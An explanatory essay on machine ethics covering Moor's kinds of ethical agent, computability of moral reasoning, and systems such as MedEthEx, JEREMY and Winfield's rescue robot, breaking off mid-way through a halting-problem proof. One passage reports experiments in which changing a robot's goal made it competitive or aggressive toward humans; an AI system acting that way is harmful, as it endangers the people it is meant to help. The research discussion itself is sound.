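# Which parts of morality a machine can process, and whether a machine can be a full ethical agent

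## Kinds of ethical agent, and what it means for a machine to process morality

Machine ethics is the study of whether and how computers and robots can take moral considerations into account when they act. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) distinguishes it from computer ethics, which deals with what people do with their computers rather than what the machines themselves do. Researchers call a machine that takes moral considerations into account an artificial moral agent. The term does not settle how much of a moral decision a machine can carry out, or whether a machine that carries out much of one needs the consciousness and free will that people usually attribute to one another.

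In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor discussed disaster relief after Hurricane Katrina, which destroyed much of New Orleans. He judged the human response dangerously incompetent. A robot can track far more information than a person and contact aid outlets instantly, so it might distribute help more competently and with less bias. But at some point it would have to decide whom to help first.

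A human coordinator with only one boat might have to decide whether to send it to a nursing home where the generator is failing or to a family on a roof across town.

- Notice what matters. In an hour of radio traffic, the failing generator counts and the name of the street mostly does not.
- Apply principles. "Help those in the most danger first" says nothing about boats until somebody works out who is in the most danger tonight.
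- Foresee results, such as how long the batteries will last and whether the boat can get through.
- Weigh. Thirty people at some risk stand against four at high risk, and perhaps the coordinator has already promised the family a boat.
- Choose values. Somebody has to hold that lives come before property, and that a resident's age does or does not count.
- Act for reasons. The coordinator sends the boat to the nursing home because the residents may die, and not because the route is shorter.
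- Answer for the outcome. If the family drowns, their relatives can demand an explanation, and the coordinator may owe them more than an explanation.

Nobody does these things one at a time and in this order. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach complained that philosophers treat moral decision-making mainly as reasoning, when everyday reasoning rests on a vast store of experience, on emotions, on an understanding of what others believe and want, and often on unconscious processes. The list is a way to divide up the engineering work, not a theory of the mind. Engineers need to divide it because they have to design each mechanism behind good judgement separately, and Wallach noted that overlooking one small consideration can make a robotics project fail.

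### Moor's four kinds

Moor sorted machines by how ethics enters their behaviour. The weakest kind, the *ethical impact agent*, is any machine whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not. A digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner arrive at appointments on time. So do the robot camel jockeys used in Qatar, because they reduce the exploitation of children as riders.

An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually about safety or security. For example, aircraft have devices that warn the pilot when the ground is close, and a cash machine checks the account, pays out the right amount and often limits daily withdrawals. Moor described these as designed reflexes and a kind of built-in virtue. He pointed out that vice can be built in too, as when a virus makes a computer send spam. According to *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral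 Values?* (2024), the cash machine lacks an explicit representation of morality. It deals honestly with customers without having any internal representation of honesty.

An *explicit ethical agent* identifies and processes ethical information about a variety of situations and works out what should be done, even when principles conflict. Moor says such a machine acts from ethics and not merely according to ethics. The examples in 2009 came from fiction, such as Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before acting (do not harm humans, obey them, protect yourself, in that order of priority). Moor thought the laws themselves were poor. A robot that followed them thoroughly might have to roam the world preventing harm, or interfere with its owner's plans because most plans carry some risk. Asimov's robots still count as explicit agents because they use principles to work out what to do,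 even if those principles are poor.

Moor left open how a machine might get its ethical knowledge, whether from a large hand-written script, from training a neural network, or from an evolutionary search over programs. A sophisticated explicit agent was "futuristic" at the time, but that description may no longer fit, since language models now give moral verdicts, with reasons, on almost any situation a user describes. Whether that makes them explicit agents depends on the minimum one requires of an explicit agent.

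The highest category is the *full ethical agent*, and a normal adult human is the prime example. Summaries of the difference between full and explicit agents can mislead readers into thinking that it is the ability to justify a verdict. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes Moor's 2006 definition, on which a full agent makes explicit ethical judgements and "generally is competent to reasonably justify them". The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) also includes justification in the definition, then gives consciousness, free will and intentionality as part of the reason why only humans currently qualify. Intentionality is the property that mental states have of being about something, as a fear of flooding is about flooding.

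Consciousness, intentionality and free will separate Moor's full ethical agents from explicit ones. The ability to justify judgments doesn't separate them, because Moor proposed to test explicit agents by asking for their justifications and comparing these with those of good human decision-makers. Breadth doesn't either, because Moor had both kinds judging a wide variety of situations. An explicit agent could therefore, in principle, give the same verdicts and reasons as a thoughtful human and still not be a full ethical agent. Moor thought full agency in robots unlikely in the foreseeable future, if it ever comes, and recommended explicit agents as the target for research. Moor also replied to those who think nothing can do ethics without consciousness or free will, and those replies need to be considered alongside the objections.

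The lower boundary, between implicit and explicit agents, is less clear. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, conceded that the difference may sometimes be a matter of degree, and that an explicit agent might only act *as if* it had general principles. Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, argued that the problem is deeper because the word "ethical" changes meaning between the two labels. An implicit ethical agent is one that behaves acceptably, as opposed to, say, a cash machine that cheats its customers. An explicit ethical agent is one that deals with ethical questions, as opposed to a machine that deals with none, so it could reason about ethics at length and still behave terribly.

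Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, objected that Moor's distinction depends on a machine's internal logic, which in complex systems is often too opaque for anyone to inspect. They proposed a test that an outside observer could apply. A machine is an explicit agent if some theory of which actions are ethical partly predicts its behaviour, and does so better than any rival theory, and if nobody is in a position to guarantee that it will always choose one of those actions. For example, if the manufacturer of a robot floor cleaner can prove that it will never push a toddler down the stairs, the cleaner is an implicit agent. If the manufacturer can show only that the cleaner generally avoids such things, because it predicts consequences and takes them into account when choosing, it is an explicit agent.

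One advantage of this definition is that it could apply to a neural network. Oddly, though, a robot that provably consulted Asimov's laws without error would count as an implicit ethical agent rather than an explicit one, which is not the case under Moor's definition. Moor's definition is vague at the edge, but it better suits the question of which parts of morality a machine can process, because what happens between input and output matters more to that question than whether an observer can guarantee the result.

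### Two scales instead of four kinds

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, in *Moral Machines* (2009), placed machines on two scales: autonomy and sensitivity to values. Fossa (2020) describes their diagram in *Etica funzionale*. Operational morality is the corner where both are low, and it covers passive devices with some ethical purpose, such as a gun's safety catch or a speed bump. Full moral agency is the opposite corner, where both are high, and it covers agents that can bear responsibility and deserve trust. So far, only humans are there. Functional morality is everything in between. An arrow on the diagram shows that technology, left to itself, tends to drift towards more autonomy. Sensitivity to values is harder to build, and supplying it is the task of machine ethics.

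A machine can be high on one of the two scales and low on the other. An autopilot has plenty of autonomy and almost no ethical sensitivity, while a program that teaches medical ethics may have the reverse. A profile of Wallach in the student magazine Yale Scientific gave simpler examples: a hammer has neither property, and a thermostat is sensitive to temperature and has the autonomy to turn on a furnace. The thermostat example uses "sensitivity" loosely, since temperature is not a value. A better example from the same article is a care robot whose patient refuses to take medication. If the designers foresaw the refusal and programmed a response, the robot's morality is still operational and belongs entirely to the designers.

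An article in Philosophy Now explains that functional morality becomes necessary once designers can no longer predict how a system will behave with new inputs. The machine then has to process moral considerations itself when choosing what to do. A review of *Moral Machines* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews praises Wallach and Allen for a criterion that does not exclude machines from the start. They require only that a moral agent monitor and regulate its behaviour in light of the harm it may do or the duties it may neglect. For language models, *Black Box Deployed* (2025) similarly sets aside metaphysical free will and requires "functional autonomy", the practical ability to carry out complex moral tasks and adapt to new situations without constant human oversight.

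The two schemes partly agree, since Moor's implicit agents fall under operational morality and his explicit agents under functional morality. They differ on full moral agency. Wallach and Allen's diagram places it further along the same scales of autonomy and sensitivity as a speed bump and an autopilot, which suggests that a machine with enough of both would reach it. On Moor's scheme, a machine could have any amount of both and still lack consciousness. Fossa objects to putting humans and machines on common scales at all, for reasons related to who sets the values.

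### Three tests, and a question they leave out

Researchers have no single definition of what it means for a computer to process part of morality. In an interview for the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), Colin Allen recalled that he began by asking whether the theories of Kant or Bentham could be computed. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, who helped to found the field, aimed to show that ethics is "representable and computable", a phrase from *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). Wallach called machine ethics an inquiry into whether moral decision-making is "computationally tractable". These phrases don't all mean the same thing. Here, a part of morality counts as machine-processable if it passes three tests.

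Allen and colleagues observed that engineers are very good at well-specified tasks but that there is "no clear task specification for moral behavior". Chess is easy to specify because the input is a position, the output is a legal move, and good moves are the ones that win games. In morality, engineers have no correct output to aim for until somebody decides, for example, whether a robot should rush to help a stranger if that delays its owner's errand.

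The same difficulty arises outside ethics. *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979) distinguishes decisions under clear standards from decisions under fuzzy ones. Betting on horses has a clear standard, so we can judge a bettor by his winnings without asking for his reasons. Choosing a career or grading an essay has no such standard, so we have to look at the reasons. Moor's example of a machine working under fuzzy standards was MYCIN, a 1970s program that recommended antibiotics using more than 200 if-then rules and could explain its conclusions. Experts sometimes disagreed about the right therapy, but in a preliminary evaluation they found 75% of its recommendations acceptable. So a task can sometimes be specified even when its standards are fuzzy. But doctors agree that the patient should recover, while in moral cases people may disagree about the goal as well.

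A computer may be unable to compute the output at all, because some classes of question are *undecidable*, meaning that no single algorithm answers every question in the class correctly. The standard example is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop running. Moor remarked that this limit seems to apply to humans as well as machines. Whether any class of moral questions is undecidable would have to be settled by proof.

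One test is whether a machine can compute the output in time. A problem is *intractable* if a computer could solve it in principle but not within any practical period once it grows large. Allen and colleagues suspected that some key ethical principles are intractable, because the consequences of any action go on essentially without limit. A calculation that Moor took from Arthur Samuel, who wrote an early checkers program, illustrates the scale. Exploring the game completely would mean examining about 10⁴⁰ choices of move, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three choices per billionth of a second. Samuel's program instead looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a weighted formula, and adjusted the weights as it played. It went on to beat a human champion. A machine that can't compute an exact answer in time may therefore still do the task well with a shortcut, but judging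 how good the shortcut is requires some way to score it.

A separate question is whether producing the right output amounts to doing the thing. Hardly anyone worries about this with checkers, since a program that makes the moves is playing. Moor distinguished a narrow sense of "making a decision", in which a coin toss can settle the matter, from a broad sense that includes investigating and evaluating the options. In his view, Samuel's checkers program made decisions in the broad sense. Its lack of consciousness did not rule this out, because people make many decisions without being aware of making them, for instance when driving in heavy traffic.

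Moral cases are less clear. Cave and colleagues defined ethical reasoning as processing information to solve an ethical problem, and explicitly chose the weak sense of "reasoning", which covers any automated inference. They acknowledged a more demanding sense, which involves conscious thought or an understanding of what is at stake, and accepted that some people will think only that kind of reasoning should be called "ethical". Allen and colleagues also set the matter aside, and took as their engineering problem how to get machines to act as if they were moral agents. If the relief robot sends the drowned family's relatives a well-worded apology, the text may be exactly what a decent coordinator would have written, but the three tests can't settle whether the robot has thereby answered for its decision.

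A machine can make decisions of great consequence while doing very little ethical reasoning, even in the weak sense. Cave and colleagues imagined a system that watches patients through a camera, infers their blood sugar and offers insulin when the level reaches a threshold. Inferring blood sugar from video is hard, but the ethical problem is trivial because people have already reduced it to a single rule. They contrasted this system with a healthcare robot that has to infer, from examples, when the duty to protect a patient's health outweighs the duty to respect the patient's refusal. Both systems can be described as making moral decisions, but the healthcare robot does far more ethical reasoning to reach them.

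### What a program can take over, and the residue

*Is Computer Ethics Computable?* (Lanzarone and Gobbo, 2008), a conference paper, is the most direct attempt to say how much of ethics can be computed. Lanzarone and Gobbo began with two ways of teaching good behaviour, using an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. One parent tells a child that all men and boys must take off their hats before entering a church. Another takes off his own hat and tells the child that this is how to behave. The rule still has to be interpreted, and the demonstration leaves it unclear which features of the act matter. Lanzarone and Gobbo concluded that a machine would need both rules and experience of cases.

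They then showed how a program can apply a rule that has exceptions. In their example, behaviour is wrong if it causes a bad effect and the program cannot prove that the case is exceptional. A case is exceptional if the agent was reacting to something that supplies an acceptable motive and the reaction was not out of proportion. Given five agents, the program classifies the behaviour of three as wrong: one injures somebody over a gentle invitation, one responds to an insult with violence, and one lies in the face of a valid accusation. It does not classify as wrong injuring an attacker in self-defence, or lying against a false accusation to save a friend's life. If the programmer adds the fact that the lie about the valid accusation would also save a friend's life, the program no longer classifies that lie as wrong. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic because new information can remove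 a conclusion as well as add one. Much ordinary moral argument works this way, unlike classical logic.

The program handles all of this. But the programmers entered almost all the moral content as facts: that damage is bad, that a physical attack justifies violent self-defence, and that an insult does not. The program derives what follows from these facts but does not determine what counts as proportionate.

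Lanzarone and Gobbo provisionally concluded that ethics is "un-computable in general", because no finite set of axioms seems able to capture it. They also concluded that a machine can compute part of ethics if it learns from cases as well as following rules. They hoped that extending this part would show more clearly what remains, which they called the "residue". They took the word from Alan Turing, who used it in 1948 for whatever intelligence needs beyond discipline.

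Their inference from "no finite axioms" to "un-computable" does not hold under a strict definition of computability. The arithmetic of whole numbers with addition alone has no finite set of first-order axioms, yet an algorithm can decide every statement in it. Their examples support the more modest claim that people cannot write ethics down in advance as a complete list of rules. Any such list would leave out part of ethics, but the examples don't establish what kind of thing that part is. It might be questions no algorithm can answer, things a machine could learn but nobody can state, or something that is not a matter of computing answers at all.

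### The two claims

One claim is that a machine can process some parts of morality, such as applying a stated principle to a described case, but not others. The parts usually said to be beyond it are choosing values and answering for a wrong. Another claim is that some autonomous machines could make moral decisions without being full ethical agents. This second claim is about what machines could do. Moor treated whether people should let them do it as a separate question. A robot might be perfectly competent to choose a person's next meal, for example, but the person could still reasonably prefer to choose it.

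The claim about machines depends on the claim about morality. If each of the seven things the relief coordinator does required consciousness or free will, a machine without them would have no share in a moral decision. The claim about machines therefore requires that such a machine can process some of these parts, and that in at least some cases those parts add up to a decision. The relief robot seems to be a candidate for such a case. People set the values beforehand and answer for the outcome afterwards, and in between the robot picks out what is relevant, applies the principles, forecasts and weighs. One observer will say that the robot decided who got the boat, while another will say that people decided and the robot worked out what their decision implied for one boat on one night. They could disagree about this even if they agreed completely on which parts a machine can process, because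 they disagree about whether processing those parts is enough to count as deciding.

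## Applying moral principles that people have supplied

Practical work in machine ethics began with one of the easier items on the relief coordinator's list, applying a stated principle to a described case. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* found 49 papers covering 48 ethical machines that had either been built or been described in enough detail for someone else to build them. These systems are mostly of historical interest now, since anyone who wants a moral verdict from a computer will probably ask a language model. But a reader can follow every step from principle to verdict, so it is fairly easy to see what the machine works out and what people have to supply.

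The principles can take forms such as a rule, a set of competing duties, or a quantity to maximise. It isn't always obvious which moral theory a program follows. Two philosophers and a computer scientist classified the survey's papers by theory and still disagreed on four of them after several rounds.

### Rules in logic

Ordinary logic deals with what is true. *Deontic logic* adds operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. A programmer needs only one of them, because the other two can be defined from it. If O(p) means that p is obligatory, then p is forbidden when O(not p) holds, and p is permitted when it is not forbidden. Suppose a program is given the rule "if a group is in the most danger, helping it is obligatory" and the fact that the nursing home is in the most danger. It can derive in one step that helping the nursing home is obligatory.

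Conflicting duties are harder to handle. Suppose the coordinator has promised the boat to the family on the roof, and the program also has a rule that keeping promises is obligatory. There is only one boat, so helping the nursing home rules out helping the family. Standard deontic logic has an axiom that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden, so the two rules now produce a contradiction. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, including a duty to sink the boat. Wright argued in *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines* that programmers dealing with legal duties should have the machine expose such conflicts, rather than design the logic to work around them, so that people can add the missing qualification. For the boat, that might be a clause that a promise lapses when other lives are at greater risk.

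Immanuel Kant proposed a single test for any rule a person might act on, which looks better suited to a computer than a long list of rules. He called the rule behind an action a *maxim*, and held that people should act only on maxims that they could at the same time will to be universal laws. The test differs from the Golden Rule because it depends on whether a person can suppose, without contradiction, that everybody acts on the maxim, not on whether that person would enjoy the result.

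Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, considered three ways for a computer to run this test. In the simplest, the computer derives verdicts from facts and checks for contradictions. The second adds commonsense reasoning, in which new information can overturn conclusions. The third treats deliberation as similar to belief revision, the process of adjusting a whole body of beliefs when a new one doesn't fit. Powers aimed only for a "simulacrum of ethical deliberation", and thought that many humans may do no better.

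*Deontological Machine Ethics*, an earlier paper by Powers, raises the worry that a bare consistency test may be vacuous because it would forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. The maxim "I will lie to get money" does not contradict itself. It fails the test only when combined with facts about how promises and trust work, which somebody has to supply. Powers did not build a system. According to *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020), all three proposals stayed abstract, and it was unclear how a machine would update its system of maxims to include a new one.

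Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, built a system by adding Kant's test as an axiom to a version of deontic logic. Obligations in this logic are conditional, so the basic statement is "A is obligatory in context B". The system runs in Isabelle, a program that searches for proofs. To check the formalisation, Singh wrote down properties that Kantian ethics ought to have and used Isabelle to look for a proof of each one or a counterexample to it. The system did better on these tests than two other attempts to formalise Kant. Isabelle can also list the facts that a proof used, so a person who dislikes a verdict can see which premises to dispute.

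Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, worked through an example in full. Karli wants money to travel and thinks of promising to repay her friend Jan, with no intention of doing so. Her maxim has two parts, an action (falsely promising Jan) and a purpose (having travel money). The derivation goes like this:

1. Replace the names with variables. The universal law then reads: everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody.
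2. Add three background facts. Somebody besides Karli wants travel money. A promise to repay brings in money only if the other person believes it. People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.
3. Suppose that Karli wills the universal law. Then somebody makes a false promise, so nobody believes promises, so promising does not bring in money.
4. Suppose that Karli also wills her own maxim. A rational agent who does something for a purpose takes it to be a means to that purpose, so Karli wills that her promise does bring in money.
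5. These contradict each other, so the maxim is impermissible.

The approach is attractive because none of the background facts is about right or wrong. A program that starts from "do not lie" only repeats its programmer's belief, while this one derives a moral verdict from facts about trust and money. The same method rules out murdering a rival for a job, since in a world where everybody did that, the murderer could not expect to keep the job for long.

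Olson's third fact is too strong as written, because it implies that a single false promise, such as Karli's own, stops everyone from believing any promise, including hers. The contradiction then appears before anything has become a universal law, so the proof would condemn her without using the part of the test that makes it Kantian. Olson acknowledges that in reality promising survives the occasional liar, and that the logic needs ways to express "few" and "most" as well as "all" and "some". The argument could then work as it should, because trust would survive a single false promise but not universal lying.

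Olson's logic has another odd result because it defines an act as obligatory for a purpose if omitting it for that purpose is forbidden. The logic forbids Karli to adopt the maxim of never helping anyone in order to have more leisure, because willing anything requires being alive, and nobody stays alive without some help from others. It is therefore a theorem that Karli must help somebody *in order to have leisure time*. Most people would agree that she should help somebody, but not for that reason.

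### Exceptions

Olson criticized earlier systems because their rules apply only to actions. A rule such as "do not harm" would forbid a surgeon from cutting into a willing patient. Olson's logic avoids this by including the purpose of the action. A surgeon may cut into a willing patient to save a life, because this would still save lives if every surgeon did it.

The usual repair is to write an exception into the rule, but exceptions have their own exceptions. A surgeon may cut a patient who has consented, unless the surgeon obtained that consent by lying about the risks. An unconscious patient can't consent, but in an emergency the surgeon should operate anyway, unless the patient left written instructions against it. If a program uses classical logic and has derived "this cut is forbidden", it cannot withdraw that conclusion when given the fact that the patient consented. The programmer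 can avoid this only by listing every exception in the rule, and then the program can't apply the rule until it has proved that none of them holds.

*Defeasible* rules, like those in Lanzarone and Gobbo's program, avoid the problem because they apply unless the program can prove an exception. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* describes how other researchers used a similar tool, a non-monotonic language called answer set programming, to formalise Kant's categorical imperative and Benjamin Constant's objection to it. The objection concerned whether a person must tell the truth to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding.

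When a program uses defaults, its verdict can depend on what information is missing. If the hospital's record doesn't mention consent, the program treats the patient as not having consented, which may be the safer mistake in surgery but won't always be. Olson's logic also has a default, which counts a maxim as impermissible if the system can't prove it permissible. Somebody has to choose the default, and that is a moral choice, though it may look like a technical setting.

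### Duties that compete

The philosopher W. D. Ross thought no single principle could account for all of morality. He listed seven duties: keeping promises, making amends, returning favours, justice, doing good, avoiding harm and improving oneself. Each is *prima facie*, meaning it counts unless a stronger duty outweighs it. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger in a given case. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) objected that this allows people to rationalise whatever they feel like doing, and set out to replace intuition with a procedure.

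Their program, MedEthEx, handled one dilemma. A competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a healthcare worker recommended, and the worker can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties bear on the choice, and each action gets a score for each of them:

- Non-maleficence (preventing harm to the patient) runs from −2 to +2.
- Beneficence (improving the patient's quality of life) also runs from −2 to +2.
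- Respect for autonomy is −1 for trying again, +1 for accepting a decision that is not fully the patient's own, and +2 for accepting one that is.

The program learned from four cases. The scores below are in the order non-maleficence, beneficence, autonomy.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Try again | Accept | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
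| A drug that would only ease symptoms, because of false rumours about its safety | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
| Simple surgery on a facial growth that has ruined his social life, because he is depressed | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

The right answers came from the work of two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the project's own ethicist. The program then subtracted the scores of the wrong action from those of the right one. For the antibiotic this gives −4 on non-maleficence, −4 on beneficence and +3 on autonomy. It used inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for a set of logical conditions that fit every correct example and no incorrect one. It ended up with four conditions, and one action is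 preferable to another if any of them holds:

1. Autonomy favours it by at least 3.
2. Non-maleficence counts against it by no more than 1, beneficence by no more than 3 and autonomy by no more than 1.
3. Non-maleficence favours it by at least 1, and autonomy counts against it by no more than 2.
4. Beneficence favours it by at least 3, and autonomy counts against it by no more than 2.

In the antibiotic case, accepting the refusal meets condition 1 because it scores exactly 3 higher on autonomy than trying again. Trying again meets none of the conditions, because none allows an option to score 3 lower on autonomy. So the program recommends accepting the refusal, although the patient will probably die.

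In words, the learned rule is that a healthcare worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either some harm or a severe loss of benefit. The rule gives an answer for all 18 possible versions of the dilemma, which combine three levels of harm, three levels of benefit and two kinds of decision. The worker should accept the refusal in all nine versions where the decision is fully autonomous, and challenge it in seven of the other nine. Four examples were enough to learn the rule because the program treated nearby cases as having the same answer until somebody showed otherwise.

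Anderson and colleagues rejected the simpler method of giving each duty a weight and adding up the results because they considered it not expressive enough, and their own cases support them. If *n*, *b* and *a* are the weights of non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy, the chemotherapy case requires 2*n* + 2*b* to be greater than 2*a*, so autonomy must weigh less than the other two combined. The antibiotic case requires 3*a* to be greater than 4*n* + 4*b*, so autonomy must weigh more than the other two combined. No set of positive weights can satisfy both requirements. The experts seem to have had a threshold in mind, where how much is at stake stops mattering once a decision is fully the patient's own.

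Condition 1 fits poorly with Ross's theory because, within this dilemma, it makes respect for a fully autonomous decision absolute. No scores for harm and benefit can override it. In the 2021 interview by Anderson and colleagues, Susan Leigh Anderson said that no duty should count as absolute, since another duty might be stronger on some occasion. Condition 1 may be right when the only alternative is to keep pestering a patient who has made up his mind, but it would be a bad rule for a patient with a contagious disease. MedEthEx would not distinguish between these cases, because its harm scores cover only harm to the patient.

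The program's verdicts are also very sensitive to one input. If the person entering the antibiotic case decides that the patient's religious belief is an irrational fear, and scores accepting his refusal as +1 for autonomy instead of +2, the autonomy gap shrinks to 2, trying again meets condition 3, and the recommendation reverses. By the program's standard, a fully autonomous decision requires enough understanding, no outside pressures such as lack of money, and no inner ones such as pain or irrational fear. Deciding whether a man's faith meets that standard is much harder than checking four inequalities. MedEthEx had an interface that helped users choose the scores by asking them questions, which they had to answer themselves.

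Anderson and colleagues built an adviser instead of a machine that acts, partly because people can supply information that a program lacks. They also wanted the adviser to hand difficult cases back to people, and accepted that it could learn a principle only where experts agree on the answers.

Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson later generalised the method in a program called GenEth. GenEth builds up the relevant features and duties through a dialogue with an ethicist, who enters and judges cases, rather than starting from a fixed list of duties. It then derives a principle for the domain. The Andersons tested the principles by comparing the judgments they produced with those of ethicists, which they called an Ethical Turing Test. This is a better check than seeing whether a program reproduces the opinions of the person who trained it, but it still measures agreement with experts, who may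 be wrong.

### Adding up consequences

Before MedEthEx, the same team had programmed the theory that most openly invites calculation. Hedonistic act utilitarianism, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham, holds that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everybody equally. Their program, JEREMY, asked the user to name each person affected by each possible action, and to choose from a menu how pleasant or unpleasant the effect would be (2, 1, 0, −1 or −2) and how likely it was (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). It multiplied the two numbers for each person, added up the products and recommended the action with the highest total. A fuller version also takes duration into account:

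*Total net pleasure = the sum, over everyone affected, of intensity × duration × probability*

Made-up numbers for the relief coordinator's boat show how the calculation works. Sending the boat to the nursing home would spare 30 residents mild distress (intensity 1) for one day, and it is "somewhat likely" (0.5) to get there in time, so the total is 30 × 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 15. Sending it to the roof would spare a family of four severe distress (intensity 2) for two days, and it is "very likely" (0.8) to succeed, so the total is 4 × 2 × 2 × 0.8 = 12.8. The boat therefore goes to the nursing home. If the user thinks the route to the nursing home looks worse and picks "not very likely" (0.2) from the menu instead, the same theory, arithmetic and other entries give the nursing home a total of only 6, and the boat goes to the family on the roof.

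Anderson and colleagues argued that a machine could follow this theory at least as well as a person, and perhaps better, because people estimate where they should calculate, favour themselves and their friends, and overlook some of their options. This seems right about the arithmetic if somebody has already listed the options and effects, but a machine that had to trace all the consequences itself would face a much larger search. The team gave up on the theory because most ethicists think it conflicts with intuition, as it could permit killing one person to save five. Ross's separate duties of doing good and avoiding harm were meant to block that result, which is partly what led the team to MedEthEx.

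### A robot that looks ahead

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, built robots that predict the consequences of actions themselves, rather than relying on users to do so as JEREMY did. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a joint paper by several machine ethicists, Winfield said the aim was scientific. He wanted to find out whether moral behaviour can be modelled computationally and what machinery that takes. He was convinced that the machinery has to include a model of the agent itself and of other agents, so that it can predict the consequences of their actions. He remained sceptical about using such robots in the real world.

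Winfield, Blum and Liu reported the best-known trials in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014). A small wheeled robot shared an arena with a hole and with other robots that stood in for humans. The stand-ins could not detect the hole and rolled towards it. Before each move, the first robot ran its possible next actions through an internal simulation of the arena and scored the outcomes for itself and the stand-ins. If all its actions left the stand-ins equally safe, it chose one that was safe for itself. Otherwise it chose the action with the least bad outcome for a stand-in, even if that meant leaving its route and risking a collision to intercept one.

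With one stand-in heading for the hole, the robot reliably got there in time. When two were in danger at once, it saved neither of them in 14 of 33 runs. The robot kept choosing again which one to save, and nothing committed it to its previous choice. When the two were in roughly equal danger, a small change in their positions could make the one it hadn't chosen look more urgent, so the robot turned back and forth until both had fallen in.

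The principle "Save whoever you can" was a good one for the situation, and either choice would have complied with it. The robot failed because it lacked a tendency to stick with a decision once made, which a human lifeguard has without thinking about it. A programmer could add that quite easily after seeing the robot dither, but might not think of it beforehand. Wallach warned about this kind of small oversight.

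In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), Vanderelst and Winfield showed that a small change can make an ethical robot behave unethically. A robot that can predict how its actions will affect a person, and choose the ones that are good for that person, can also choose the ones that are bad. In a series of experiments, they changed only what the robot counted as a good outcome, and the helpful robot became competitive or aggressive. They concluded that building ethical robots also makes unethical ones easier to build, and that engineering alone can't prevent this, so laws are needed too.

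The result also applies to programs that give advice. Reversing the sign of JEREMY's total would make it recommend whatever causes the most misery, and MedEthEx would have learned the opposite rule just as readily from a teacher who gave the opposite answers. People set each program's priorities before it handles its first case, and its skill at applying them is no evidence that they are good.

### The description

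All these machines take a principle and a description of a case and work out a verdict. They do well on the three tests for whether a machine can process a part of morality. The output is clear enough to check, an algorithm can produce it, and in cases this small it takes very little time. Nobody disputes that a computer can do this much, and computers are often better at it than people.

Olson's logic needs no list of forbidden acts, but people still supplied the test and the account of what a rational agent must will. The description of the act is easier to overlook than these, and probably matters more. Olson gives the example of describing a murder as "Karli destroys a collection of cells". This is true, but a maxim about destroying cells may well pass the test that the maxim about murder fails. The logic doesn't determine which description to use. Philosophers who work on Kant have argued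 that choosing one probably takes moral intuition and judgement, and Olson concedes that the logic may therefore reduce the moral intuition that people have to supply without removing the need for it.

The same thing happens in the other designs. Somebody decides that a refusal is fully autonomous in MedEthEx, and who counts as affected in JEREMY. Winfield's robot comes closest to describing its own situation, since it tracks where everything is, but its designers had specified which objects in the arena to treat as human and that falling into the hole was the worst outcome for them.

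A machine can therefore apply a good principle correctly and still get the case wrong. In the flood, the principle "help those in the most danger first" may be indisputable, and the derivation may take only one line. But a volunteer who takes the family's call and types "four people on roof, waiting" instead of "four people on roof, water rising" has largely decided where the boat goes.

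## Moral questions that no algorithm can settle, or settle in time

A computer with a good principle and an accurate description of the case can still fail to find the right answer. There may be no algorithm that always finds it, which makes the question undecidable, or the algorithm may take too long, which makes it intractable. Undecidability is the harder limit because a faster computer cannot overcome it.

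People who apply these limits to ethics are asking either whether a machine can answer a moral question or whether anyone can verify that a machine will always act morally, and it isn't always clear which. A relief robot might always choose well even though nobody could have proved beforehand that it would. Both questions differ from uncodifiability, the thesis that no finite set of rules captures what a morally competent person judges to be right.

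### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Programs sometimes get stuck in an endless loop. Programmers would therefore like a checker that takes any program and any input, and correctly reports whether the program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that nobody can write one. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, give a proof that goes roughly like this:

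1. Suppose somebody has written the checker.
2. Use it to build another program, called Contrary. Given the text of any program, Contrary runs the checker to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
3. If the checker's answer is yes, Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, Contrary stops.
4. Now give Contrary its own text. If the checker's answer is that Contrary will stop, it loops forever. If the answer is that it will loop forever, it stops.
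5. The checker is therefore wrong about Contrary, however cleverly somebody designed it.

Running a program and waiting settles whether it ever stops only if it does stop, since a program still running after a year might stop tomorrow.

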